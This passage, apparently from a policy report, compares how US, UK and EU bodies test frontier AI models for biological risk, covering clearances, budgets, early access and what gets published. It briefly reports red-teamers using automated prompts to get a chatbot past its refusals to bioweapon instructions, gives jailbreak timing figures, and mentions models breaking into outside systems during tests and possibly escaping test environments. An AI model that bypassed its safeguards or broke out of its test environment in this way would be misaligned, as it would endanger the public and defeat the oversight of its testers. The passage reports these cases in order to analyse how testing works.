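But the proposed assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. They rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was badly designed. The findings would be harder to suppress if the assessor also had to send them to the congressional intelligence committees. The public, most allies and other developers would still learn nothing unless someone wrote an unclassified summary.

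A biological version would need different people, because the centres named in the proposal were chosen for their work on AI and cybersecurity. The three nuclear weapons laboratories are also federally funded research centres and already do biodefence research, so one could write a secret biological test and another could check it. But few people would be suitable, and those who had learned from the same classified files might miss the same problems. Microbiologists without clearances could help by reviewing the unclassified parts.

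### How a biological test would differ

The objection that one agency shouldn't both set a standard and assess its own work applies at least as strongly to biology. Hacking happens every day, so if the NSA wrongly judges a model harmless, real intrusions may soon expose the mistake. Biological attacks are very rare, so a flawed biological test could give false reassurance for years, which makes outside checking more valuable.

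The argument that test questions can help attackers may also be stronger in biology. A software company can often fix a flaw within days or weeks, which makes a task based on that flaw much less dangerous to publish. There is no similarly quick fix for a discovery that makes a disease easier to use as a weapon. This is a reason to keep some biological questions secret for a long time, but officials could still disclose the threshold and the overall result. For example, a government could announce that it would ask for stronger safeguards on any model that made novices five times as likely to complete a set of substitute laboratory tasks, without identifying the tasks.

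Testing on real targets doesn't carry over from cyber to biology. Intelligence agencies could run Mythos against the networks they wanted to protect and see what it found, but biological testers have to use substitute tasks, so secret access can't give them a direct result.

The 30-day window also suits hacking tests much better than biological ones. In the British test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so testers could fit about 16 runs into 30 days even one after another. An eight-week wet-lab study would finish nearly four weeks after the window closed. Biological testers would have to rely on benchmarks and red-teaming, or get a much earlier version of the model than the nearly finished one the framework reportedly calls for.

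A biological testing programme that left out open-weight models would have a serious gap. The government can download such a model after release and test it in secret without the developer's help, but by then it is too late to act on a bad result. Other people already have copies, and neither the developer nor the government can take them back or restore safeguards that users have removed.

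## The UK AI Security Institute and the defence laboratory at Porton Down

Britain tests AI models for biological risk through a civilian body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI works with Dstl, the defence laboratory whose biological specialists are at Porton Down. Unlike CAISI, its American counterpart, it still publishes some of its assessments, so outsiders can check its results for signs that secret knowledge improved them. Such signs would be hard to interpret, because the government has published very little about what Dstl contributes and UK AISI has far more money than CAISI.

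### What the government said Dstl would do

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the institute its present name on 14 February 2025 in a speech published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said it would work with Dstl "to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier AI". The institute uses "dual-use science" for its work on biology and chemistry, so the task was fairly specific. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described Dstl's role more loosely, as helping to assess the risks of frontier AI. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle added that the institute would share its research with allies.

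None of these statements mentions Porton Down or secret records of weapons programmes. Dstl covers many kinds of defence science, and its earlier connection to the institute was through computer security. Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead* lists Dstl and the institute among the partners of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government set up to study how AI affects national security, especially cyber threats. A partnership with Dstl therefore doesn't have to involve its biologists, though Kyle's reference to dual-use science makes it likely that this one does.

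The announcement may also have formalised an existing arrangement, since Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's later research agenda names Dstl as a partner but doesn't describe Dstl's role. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, mentions exercises and briefings with national security partners but doesn't name Dstl. The public record doesn't identify any biological test that Dstl helped to design, or show how many of its scientists take part.

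Some critics disliked the partnership for a different reason. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treated it as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, which the AI Now Institute considers risky in itself. Testing a model for danger is different from using it in a military system, but the government has published too little about the partnership for critics to see where testing ends and military use begins.

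### Evidence from job notices and staffing

The best public evidence of how the partnership works comes from job advertisements. In the summer of 2026 the institute advertised for a manager to run its chemical and biological research programme. The duties listed in the advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, include arranging data sharing and carrying out joint technical work with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence and the UK Health Security Agency, and establishing what the team needs to use classified computers.

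This goes well beyond the ministerial statements, because it describes Dstl as a working partner of the biology team in particular. The part about classified computers is ambiguous. The team may already have used some and needed more, or it may still have been arranging its first access in mid-2026. If it was still arranging access, it can't have run many models against secret material itself by then, although Dstl could have done so for it.

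Everyone appointed needs Security Check clearance, which normally allows regular access to Secret material. Two scientific posts advertised later that summer also require Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to Top Secret material. One is for a virologist and the other for a specialist in biological AI models, which work with proteins or genetic sequences rather than ordinary language. Both application forms ask whether the candidate is a citizen of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The institute may ask this because the work involves allied intelligence, or simply to help it plan the vetting.

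The AI Security Institute's job advert *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* requires a doctorate or equivalent experience in virology or a related field, experience of assessing biosecurity risks, and good judgement about evidence. Candidates must also be comfortable working "within sensitive or classified constraints where needed". The advert lists existing clearance, experience at Dstl or the Ministry of Defence, and knowledge of biological weapons issues only as advantages. The institute therefore seems to hire good scientists and then get them cleared, rather than recruit only people who already have classified knowledge.

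Press reporting suggests that it has recruited some of those people too. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some of whom came from the intelligence agencies. It doesn't give the number of inspectors or the kind of weapons they inspected. Beaumont came from GCHQ, which handles communications interception and cyber security, so his background is not evidence of expertise in biological weapons.

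A clearance also does not prove that its holder has seen classified weapons research. A virologist with Developed Vetting might use it only to hear what the intelligence agencies know about terrorist groups, and never open a file on an old weapons programme. The institute might also want its staff cleared so that they can brief ministers or protect unreleased models. A job advertisement describes the work the institute wants done, which may differ from what the new employee does.

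Still, the notices show that the institute has a practical way to use defence knowledge. A cleared biologist on its staff could ask Dstl whether a task is worth testing and understand the full answer. CAISI may be able to get similar advice through its taskforce.

The clearances also limit whom the team can hire. Security Check normally requires five years' residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting typically requires about ten. Many good virologists, especially those who recently moved to Britain, would not qualify for a post on the team, but they could still help with unclassified work as outside reviewers or contractors.

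### What the institute found in biology

The AI Security Institute published its main biological results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report draws on two years of testing more than 30 models released up to October 2025. Newer models are considerably more capable, so the figures are best read as evidence of what the institute can measure. The institute planned regular new editions, but the 2025 figures still seem to be its most detailed public ones on biology.

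| Test | Comparison | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Models answering more than 280 open-ended biology questions | People with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% | The best models scored up to 60% higher, which is about 61% |
| Models answering the questions in that set about failed experiments | Experts, who scored 44% | The best models scored almost 90% higher, which is a little over 80% |
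| Models diagnosing laboratory problems from images, in three tasks | Experts, who scored 42%, 48% and 64% | Models first beat the experts in mid-2025 |
| Non-experts writing a laboratory protocol with AI | Non-experts with only the internet | The odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high |
| Novices doing laboratory work with AI | None published | Novices "can succeed" at hard tasks |

In the fourth test, people without a scientific background wrote protocols (step-by-step instructions) for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus in the laboratory. Of the five tests, only this one has a published measure of uplift. That figure is 4.7, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9, so the benefit is very unlikely to be due to chance.

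The figure of 4.7 compares odds, meaning the number of successes for every failure, rather than how likely people were to succeed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made people nearly five times as likely to succeed, and many readers will take the result the same way. If 20 out of 100 people succeed without AI, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to about 54 successes out of 100, so AI would have made success 2.7 times as likely. The institute didn't publish the success rate of either group, so the table below shows what the same result would mean at four possible rates.

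| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI, if the odds are 4.7 times as high | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

A government would respond differently to the first and last rows. In the first row, nearly everyone still fails even with AI. Half the non-experts in the last row could already write a feasible protocol without AI, which would be alarming regardless of how much AI helped.

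The institute didn't publish the number of participants either. If the interval is the usual 95% one and each protocol counts as a separate result, the study must have included at least about 260 protocols, because fewer would have produced a wider interval. Some people may have written several, so there could have been fewer participants than protocols.

The institute used a 10-point feasibility scale for protocols written by the models. A score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AI models did the scoring, and the institute then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. The published account doesn't fully explain how the institute scored the non-experts' protocols, though it probably used the same scale.

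The laboratory checks make the scores more credible, because a protocol can look convincing on paper and fail in practice. How much more credible depends on details the institute left out, such as how many protocols it checked and how it chose them. If it tried only high-scoring protocols, it would have learned whether the markers approved bad ones, but not whether they rejected good ones. The checks also don't show what the participants could have done in a laboratory, because a skilled scientist can fill gaps in a protocol that would stop a beginner.

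By late 2024 a model could write a feasible protocol without human help, so some people in the AI group may have simply handed in its answer. The published result doesn't include the AI-only comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for detecting this.

The novice laboratory studies are closer to the real question, but the institute has published almost nothing about them. It reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. "Can succeed" could mean that two people out of fifty succeeded, or forty. The second finding does not show that using the model more caused the success. People who got further may have had more to ask about, and determined people may ask more questions and do better work.

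These results seem to conflict with the laboratory trial with 153 novices described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in which AI gave no significant uplift. Both could be right, because the tasks, models and amount of training may have differed. Without the institute's numbers, outsiders can't tell whether they really disagree.

The institute also reported that models with access to online tools could find the genetic sequences needed for a common kind of DNA design, even from general instructions, but still struggled to complete the whole design. It estimated that AI help could cut this work from weeks to days, which would help both legitimate researchers and people with bad intentions.

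### Which results needed secret knowledge

Probably none of the institute's published results depended on classified weapons expertise. The biology questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge, and the institute used civilian experts to set the standard. In the laboratory checks, the experiment itself showed whether a protocol worked. A well-funded university or company could have run all of these tests.

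The timing supports the same conclusion. Models first beat the experts on the biology questions in early 2024 and first wrote feasible protocols later that year. The institute had therefore built and run these tests before Kyle announced the work with Dstl, though the two organisations may already have been cooperating informally.

Dstl could have influenced the choice of tasks by advising whether viral recovery was worth a large study. It could also have helped interpret a result, for example by estimating how much harder the remaining work would be for someone who already had a good protocol. A reader of the published report couldn't detect either kind of help.

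Secret knowledge is most likely to matter for checking answers that the institute doesn't publish. The New York Times described four of the institute's experts using thousands of automated prompts to get past a chatbot's refusals, until it gave detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. This showed that the safeguards could fail, but not that the instructions would work. The AI Security Institute itself warns that getting an answer from a model doesn't establish whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Any good microbiologist could check the ordinary laboratory science in such an answer. But some parts of weapons work have no peaceful use, and a Dstl specialist might be the only available person who could recognise a mistake in those parts.

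The institute could find out how often this happens by giving the same set of dangerous answers to Dstl specialists and to virologists who have never seen classified material, and having each group score them separately. If the two groups nearly always agreed, classified knowledge would add little to this kind of judgement. If Dstl often rejected answers that the virologists accepted, tests by uncleared teams would probably overstate the danger, and the opposite pattern would mean that they missed some of it. The institute could publish the rate of agreement without releasing the answers.

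### Publishing some results and keeping others within government

The institute publishes general methods, broad trends and free testing software, but shares more with government departments, allies and AI developers. For example, *Long-Form Tasks*, published by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink in December 2024, explains how the institute tests whether a model can help with long scientific tasks rather than short questions. The institute names the US government and national security partners among the main audiences for its research, and says it cannot publish all its methods and aims because its work is too sensitive. In Munich, Kyle said that Britain could not publicly discuss the results of tests on models from around the world, but would share them with its allies.

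Private reporting is clearly useful when the institute finds a way round a safeguard. Beaumont reports that red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. If the institute had published them at once, anyone could have used them before the companies responded. The institute could still show the public that one model was much better protected than another released six months earlier, without revealing how to attack either. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that worked across many biological requests on the earlier model, and more than 7 hours on the later one.

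The same approach would have worked for the protocol study. The number of participants and each group's success rate would not help an attacker, and outside scientists need them to judge the result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows that a team can disclose this much about sensitive laboratory work. Its researchers registered their design in advance, settled their statistical methods before learning who had used AI, and had independent people judge the outcomes. The institute withheld its methods for high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse", which is a good reason to withhold a task's technical content but not the size of each group.

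It also removed the names of the models from its charts, so a company choosing a model for its staff, or a scientist trying to replicate a finding, can't tell which model produced which result. Developers may be more willing to provide early access if they know a bad score won't appear beside their name, but the public then has less information about particular products.

The hardest problem for readers is not knowing which studies are missing. The institute may publish only its most striking results, which would make AI look more dangerous than it is, or it may keep the worst results secret for security reasons, which would make AI look safer than it is. A public list of completed studies would help a great deal, even if some entries gave only the subject, the number of participants and whether AI had made a significant difference.

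Outside checks matter partly because a government that hopes to use a company's product has some reason to prefer good news about it. On the day it renamed the institute, the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. The agreement doesn't show that anyone softened a test. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, so the institute has taken at least one conflict of interest seriously.

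The British arrangement is still more open than the American one was by late 2026. After CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments, outside scientists could still criticise Britain's biological results but had no recent American ones to examine. This makes the gaps in the British arrangement more important, because other governments may have only the institute's figures to rely on.

### Money, staff and early access

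The institute's budget may explain its output better than its access to secrets does. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives its funding as £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in 2026. CAISI's $10 million is roughly one-eighth of that, as the Associated Press also found. The New York Times compared CAISI's figure with a British total of £360 million, which makes the gap look far wider. That total must cover several years, because it equals more than five years of funding at £66 million a year.

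A large budget is especially useful for studies involving people. Paying participants in a 200-person laboratory trial costs an estimated $800,000, which is 8% of CAISI's annual budget but less than 1% of the institute's. However, the institute spends on many subjects besides biology, including cyber attacks, crime and the control of AI systems, and it doesn't publish the biology team's share.

The gap may grow. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the institute will receive another £120 million, without giving the period it covers. The same package funds a separate organisation, which the Cabinet Office announced in *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit that will begin with the early detection of biological threats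 and faster development of vaccines and treatments. This initial work doesn't include testing chatbots for uplift, so the lab's £100 million of government money shouldn't count towards the institute's testing budget.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff and advertises salaries of up to £145,000. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* lists nearly half of that top salary as a technical allowance on top of ordinary pay. The pay is still far less than leading AI companies offer, but it has helped to attract people from OpenAI and Google. The biology team includes software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists, who together can build a test, run it on volunteers and judge the science. Most of that expertise is available without a security clearance.

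Early access to models also matters, but it explains less of the difference from the United States because CAISI has tested unreleased models too. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside America to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings about hacking six days after Anthropic announced the model. For biology, early access lets the institute warn a developer before the public can use a model, but six days is far too short for a laboratory study.

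The institute's access to AI companies and their models is incomplete. The institute says that its work with companies gives it a privileged view of how they develop AI, but The New York Times reported that its researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies share only some information. The institute also acknowledges that it often can't train a model further before testing it, so it may underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do. It has no legal power to demand more access. Better access might therefore improve its biological tests more than additional classified information would.

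The institute's work in other fields is the best evidence that general resources matter most. It has published a study of political persuasion with more than 76,000 participants and built a widely used set of software tools for testing AI, neither of which depended on knowledge of biological weapons. An organisation that can do this would probably produce good biological studies without Dstl. But the amount an institute publishes is a poor measure of how well it advises ministers. Dstl's specialists could improve that advice without publishing anything, for instance by explaining that a particular skill looks frightening in a test but that lacking it has never stopped anyone from making a weapon.

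## The EU AI Office and its contracted biological testers

Unlike UK AISI, which relies on AI developers to let it test their models, the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model by law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, to which the office belongs, has been able to fine developers that refuse. But while UK AISI can ask a defence laboratory about biological weapons, the AI Office has no weapons laboratory of its own, so it has hired outside organisations to help build its biological tests.

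### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, including a duty to address risks of large-scale harm such as CBRN incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish violations until a year later, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

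The Act now gives the Commission four main powers over these developers:

- Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information.
- Under Article 92, it can test a model, either because the information was insufficient or to investigate a large-scale risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and can request access to the model and even its source code.
- Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
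- Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Obstructing a test is one of the grounds for a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has comparable powers.

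These powers affect the kind of evidence the AI Office needs. A Dstl scientist can tell a minister in private that a model is worrying, and the minister can act on this advice without showing it to the developer. Before the Commission fines a company, it has to share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company can then challenge the fine in court. If the case depended on a classified answer key, the company's lawyers would ask to see it. EU courts have ways of handling secret evidence, but the Commission would find it much easier to defend a test that other scientists can check.

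The AI Office also receives information through a voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has refused. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a report on each advanced model's risks, which may include unpublished biological results. The developer chooses and runs most of the tests in that report, so the AI Office needs a way to check them.

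### Staff, clearances and secure rooms

A Commission official said in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* that the AI Office had about 145 staff when enforcement began. Far fewer supervise the most powerful models. Théophile Touzet, an AI researcher, put the number at about 35 and thought the job would probably take more than 150. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives almost the same figure for the unit responsible. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but it isn't clear how many would test models. By comparison, UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

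The office hopes to hire about 40 more people on temporary contracts in 2027, if the budget allows. Its call for applicants, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), lists ten kinds of technology specialist. One kind must understand AI and have expertise in at least one risk area, such as CBRN, cyberattacks or manipulation. A biologist could therefore apply, but the office might fill the posts without hiring one.

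Applicants must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages, pass a selection test and provide character references. The call doesn't require a security clearance, whereas UK AISI requires one for every post in its chemical and biological team. The AI Office may still have cleared staff. The call also covers lawyers and paralegals, the Commission could vet a recruit later for a particular job, and permanent officials and experts on loan from national governments join by other routes.

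The Commission as a whole can handle classified information under the rules in its Decision 2015/444. EU classified information has four levels: Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. To read anything above Restricted, an official must have a clearance and a need to know, and must read it in an approved area. The official's own country does the vetting. An AI Office biologist in Brussels who met these conditions could read a classified assessment of a biological threat.

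Testing a model against that assessment would be harder, because the AI Office would need a computing system that can run the model and is approved for classified information. NNSA got one by working with Anthropic and a cloud provider. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models but declined to give details. Cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade* reports that in July the Commission also announced plans for a secure platform with simulated environments, from which banks, hospitals and energy companies could learn. That platform appears to be for testing hacking. An environment can keep a model from escaping or being stolen without being approved for classified information.

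The AI Office could therefore use the Commission's classified facilities. It probably has no cleared biological weapons specialists and no classified system able to run a leading model, but this is an inference from how it recruits and from its decision to hire contractors. The Commission could settle the matter by stating how many of the office's CBRN staff hold clearances and whether the office has an approved system for testing models.

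### What the Commission is buying

In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help worth about €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The Commission split the work into six contracts, or lots. Five cover different risks, and the sixth pays for software to test models that act on their own. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the CBRN lot at €1.8 million of the €9.08 million total.

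The winners have three years to do the work, so the CBRN lot provides an average of €600,000 a year to cover four kinds of weapon. That would pay for question sets, workshops and some red-teaming, but not for many studies with human participants. Participant payments for a 200-person laboratory trial, estimated at $800,000, would use more than a third of the lot's total budget. The Commission would probably have to find extra money for such a trial or persuade a national government to pay for it.

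SamuelK, who worked for a company that advises bidders, complained that EU contracts of this kind usually go to standard consultancies that know the paperwork but not the subject. In this case specialists won. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names three main members and three subcontractors:

- FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety and red-teams models, leads the group.
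- SecureBio, also American, assesses biological threats.
- SaferAI, based in Paris, works on AI governance and risk modelling.
- GovAI, a subcontractor, helps with threat models.
- Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor, specialises in CBRN threats.
- Equistamp, a subcontractor, does the engineering for the tests.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes the work that all five risk lots involve. The right-hand column of the table is an assessment, not taken from the notice, of where secret knowledge could improve each task.

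| Task | What the AI Office receives | Possible use of secret knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Hold risk-modelling workshops | Scenarios, and thresholds for when a model becomes worrying | Making the attackers and their difficulties realistic |
| Write new tests | Questions and tasks that are private to the Commission | Choosing tasks and correcting answers |
| Adapt existing public tests | Results matched to the scenarios | Very little |
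| Write a standard procedure and report template | Assessments that are easier to compare | Very little |
| Run red-teaming and uplift studies on request | Evidence of what experts or novices can do with a model | Judging answers about work with no peaceful use |
| Give regular briefings | News of models, incidents and safeguards | Adding intelligence about real attackers |

For example, workshop participants might describe a small group with one trained biologist whose experiments keep failing. They could agree that a model becomes worrying if it solves laboratory problems better than most specialists do. SecureBio could then run its Virology Capabilities Test, an existing set of questions about practical virology, and write new questions for any part of the scenario the test doesn't cover. If the model crossed the threshold, the AI Office could order an uplift study to test whether novices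 do better with the model's help.

SecureBio (2026) expects to do most of these things. It will supply existing tests, write new ones, check the quality of tests, measure how well human experts do on them, and build software to run them.

The thresholds will need as much care as the questions. Suppose a model scores 65%, experts average 50% and the AI Office sets its threshold at 70%. Someone could cite the same score to show that the model beats experts or that it isn't dangerous enough to act on. If officials set the threshold before they see the score, a developer will find it harder to argue that they chose it to get a particular result.

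A company facing a fine would probably also point out that SaferAI, which helped to set the threshold, campaigns for strong enforcement. SaferAI helped organise a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", and its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that it wanted officials to act early. Its campaigning doesn't make its risk models wrong, and the Commission takes the final decisions.

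### Do the contractors need security clearances?

The tender notice doesn't mention clearances or classified information, but a notice is a summary, and the Commission normally puts detailed conditions for contractors in the full specifications. The public descriptions of the contract therefore don't show whether anyone in the consortium must have a clearance.

The choice of contractors is indirect evidence that most of the work is unclassified. Under the Commission's rules, a company needs both a security clearance and cleared staff to handle material marked Confidential or Secret on its premises. American organisations would also need their government's cooperation. An agreement between the EU and the United States on protecting each other's classified information makes this legally possible, but it would be awkward for a small contract. Neither FAR.AI nor SecureBio mentions clearances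 in its announcement.

Some of the consortium's staff may still have learned about weapons while working for a government, particularly those at Nemesys Insights, given its speciality. Like other former officials, they could offer their judgement but could not share the classified information behind it.

The tests the consortium writes will be "private to the Commission", which is much weaker protection than classification. Private questions need not contain anything secret, and the contractors who write them will know what they are. The Commission can run them on an ordinary secure computer and, if necessary, show them to a judge, which would be much harder with classified questions.

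### SecureBio works for two governments

SecureBio describes the European contract as its second major government award for biological tests, after one from CAISI. The US and the EU therefore get part of their testing from the same small organisation. If both use the Virology Capabilities Test, they can compare scores and notice if one of them has run it badly. The EU also gets tests that have already been checked a good deal, instead of paying for new ones.

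The disadvantage is that the two governments may overlook the same dangers. Suppose each government's tests have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. The chance that both miss it is 4% if the two sets of tests are independent and 20% if they are identical. The real overlap is probably somewhere in between, since SecureBio plans to write new tests for the Commission and CAISI has other sources of advice. But officials who saw that Brussels and Washington had both cleared a model might overestimate the strength of the evidence.

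CAISI could correct some shared mistakes through its taskforce. If a cleared specialist on the taskforce noticed that the tests ignored an important skill, CAISI could add that skill to its own version. But it might not be able to explain the change to SecureBio, which might then supply the original version to the EU. The American and European tests could therefore differ because of classified information that only the American side has.

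The AI Office could make its own tests more independent, without using classified information, by asking a second group of biologists who have not seen SecureBio's questions to write a smaller test for the same scenario. If a model did well on one test and badly on the other, officials would know to look more closely. This would catch a mistake that only SecureBio made, but not one that all biologists without access to classified files are likely to make.

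### What stops the AI Office from borrowing national experts

Several member states have defence laboratories that study biological threats, and the AI Office would save a lot of time if it could ask them to check its tests. But the laboratories' secrets belong to the governments that produced them. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state need not supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. National security also remains the responsibility of each member state. The Commission's power to demand documents from companies such as OpenAI does not extend to the French or Swedish defence ministry.

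Before the AI Office could read a classified Swedish report on an old weapons programme, Sweden would have to agree to release it to the Commission. Only cleared AI Office staff could then read it, and they could not pass it to FAR.AI without further permission. If the report contained another country's results, Sweden would probably need that country's consent as well.

One easier way to use what the laboratories know would be for a government to lend the AI Office a specialist, a common arrangement in the Commission. The specialist could attend the risk-modelling workshops and say that a scenario looked unrealistic without explaining how they knew. National secrecy law would still bind the specialist, so the contractors would have to decide how far to trust advice they couldn't check. The advice would be more convincing if specialists from two or three countries gave it independently.

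A national laboratory could also run the test. The AI Office would arrange access to the model, the laboratory would test it on its own classified system, and the Commission would receive only a broad score, much as Anthropic does from NNSA. Article 92 seems to allow this, because it lets the Commission appoint outside experts to test models on its behalf. But a developer might object to putting its most valuable model on a foreign defence ministry's computers. The Commission would also struggle to use such a score against a company, because the company would have a right to answer the case against it.

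The third possibility is a controlled but unclassified list of warning signs, like the one NNSA gave Anthropic. One member state could write it alone, so 27 governments would not have to negotiate it. The AI Office could then use the list to find gaps in the consortium's questions.

The tender notice, the job call and the consortium's announcements mention none of these arrangements. The job call does mention joint investigations with member states, but these could concern any part of the AI Act. France may be the easiest place to start, because its defence and national security secretariat helps run INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI. INESIA could introduce the AI Office to the relevant experts, so the Commission would not have to approach a weapons laboratory directly.

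The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. They can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint them to test models. The Act requires them to have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers, but it doesn't require security clearances. The panel could therefore be a good source of open criticism of the biological tests, but it would add little secret knowledge unless some members have it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

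### Getting hold of the models

In 2026, lack of access to models was a more immediate problem for the EU's biological testing than lack of classified information. UK AISI had received Anthropic's Mythos model in April. In May, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* cited Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access, without success.

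OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for computer security work, while the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without reaching an agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Parliament Magazine described OpenAI as sharing the model with the AI Office, but Regnier said at a briefing that the Commission had not yet decided who would use it. Candidates included the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. When reporters asked how the Commission would protect such a model from theft, he gave no specifics.

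Anthropic eventually chose ENISA as the first EU body to get access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the decision on 1 June, citing unnamed sources. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited an unnamed source who said the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA could use the model securely. Then, in mid-June, the US export control order cut off all foreigners from Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5, for more than two weeks.

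ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It did not have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but does not give the date it arrived. ENISA may have received Astra before or after OpenAI began releasing it to customers on 3 September.

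ENISA's work also provides very little information about biological risk, because the agency specialises in computer security and has no particular reason to ask a model about viruses when testing whether it can break into a network. ENISA might let the AI Office use its access, but the Commission announced the arrangement as one for ENISA. There is no public evidence that the AI Office tested Mythos or Astra for biological risk before their release, or that SecureBio's European tests have been used on either model.

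The new legal powers might have secured access sooner. In May, Regnier said that once they took effect the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic instead granted access under a voluntary agreement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts that five-month process with a regulator "simply using powers already available to it" and notes that the Commission didn't say whether pressure had made a difference.

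The AI Office's powers may not cover unreleased models, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The dispute over this exemption began after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubted that the Act applied, while a Commission official argued that it could if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market. The question was still open in mid-October, when Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

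A biological danger would give the Commission an even weaker argument, because a model that can explain dangerous laboratory work but has never left the developer's computers hasn't yet affected anyone in Europe. On the narrow reading of the Act, the AI Office would have to wait until the developer put the model on the EU market or agreed to an earlier test. It could still order the company to withdraw a model after release, but this would be too late for an open-weight model.

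The American export order showed that EU law cannot guarantee European testers access to American models. If the EU demanded access that the US government had banned, an American company would probably obey the US government. Security clearances wouldn't solve this, because even a fully cleared European biologist with a classified answer key would have had no access to Mythos 5 in late June.

### What the first information requests asked

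The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent requests to AI developers. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on them on 26 August, citing the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. The date of 24 August given by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the office, is therefore more likely.

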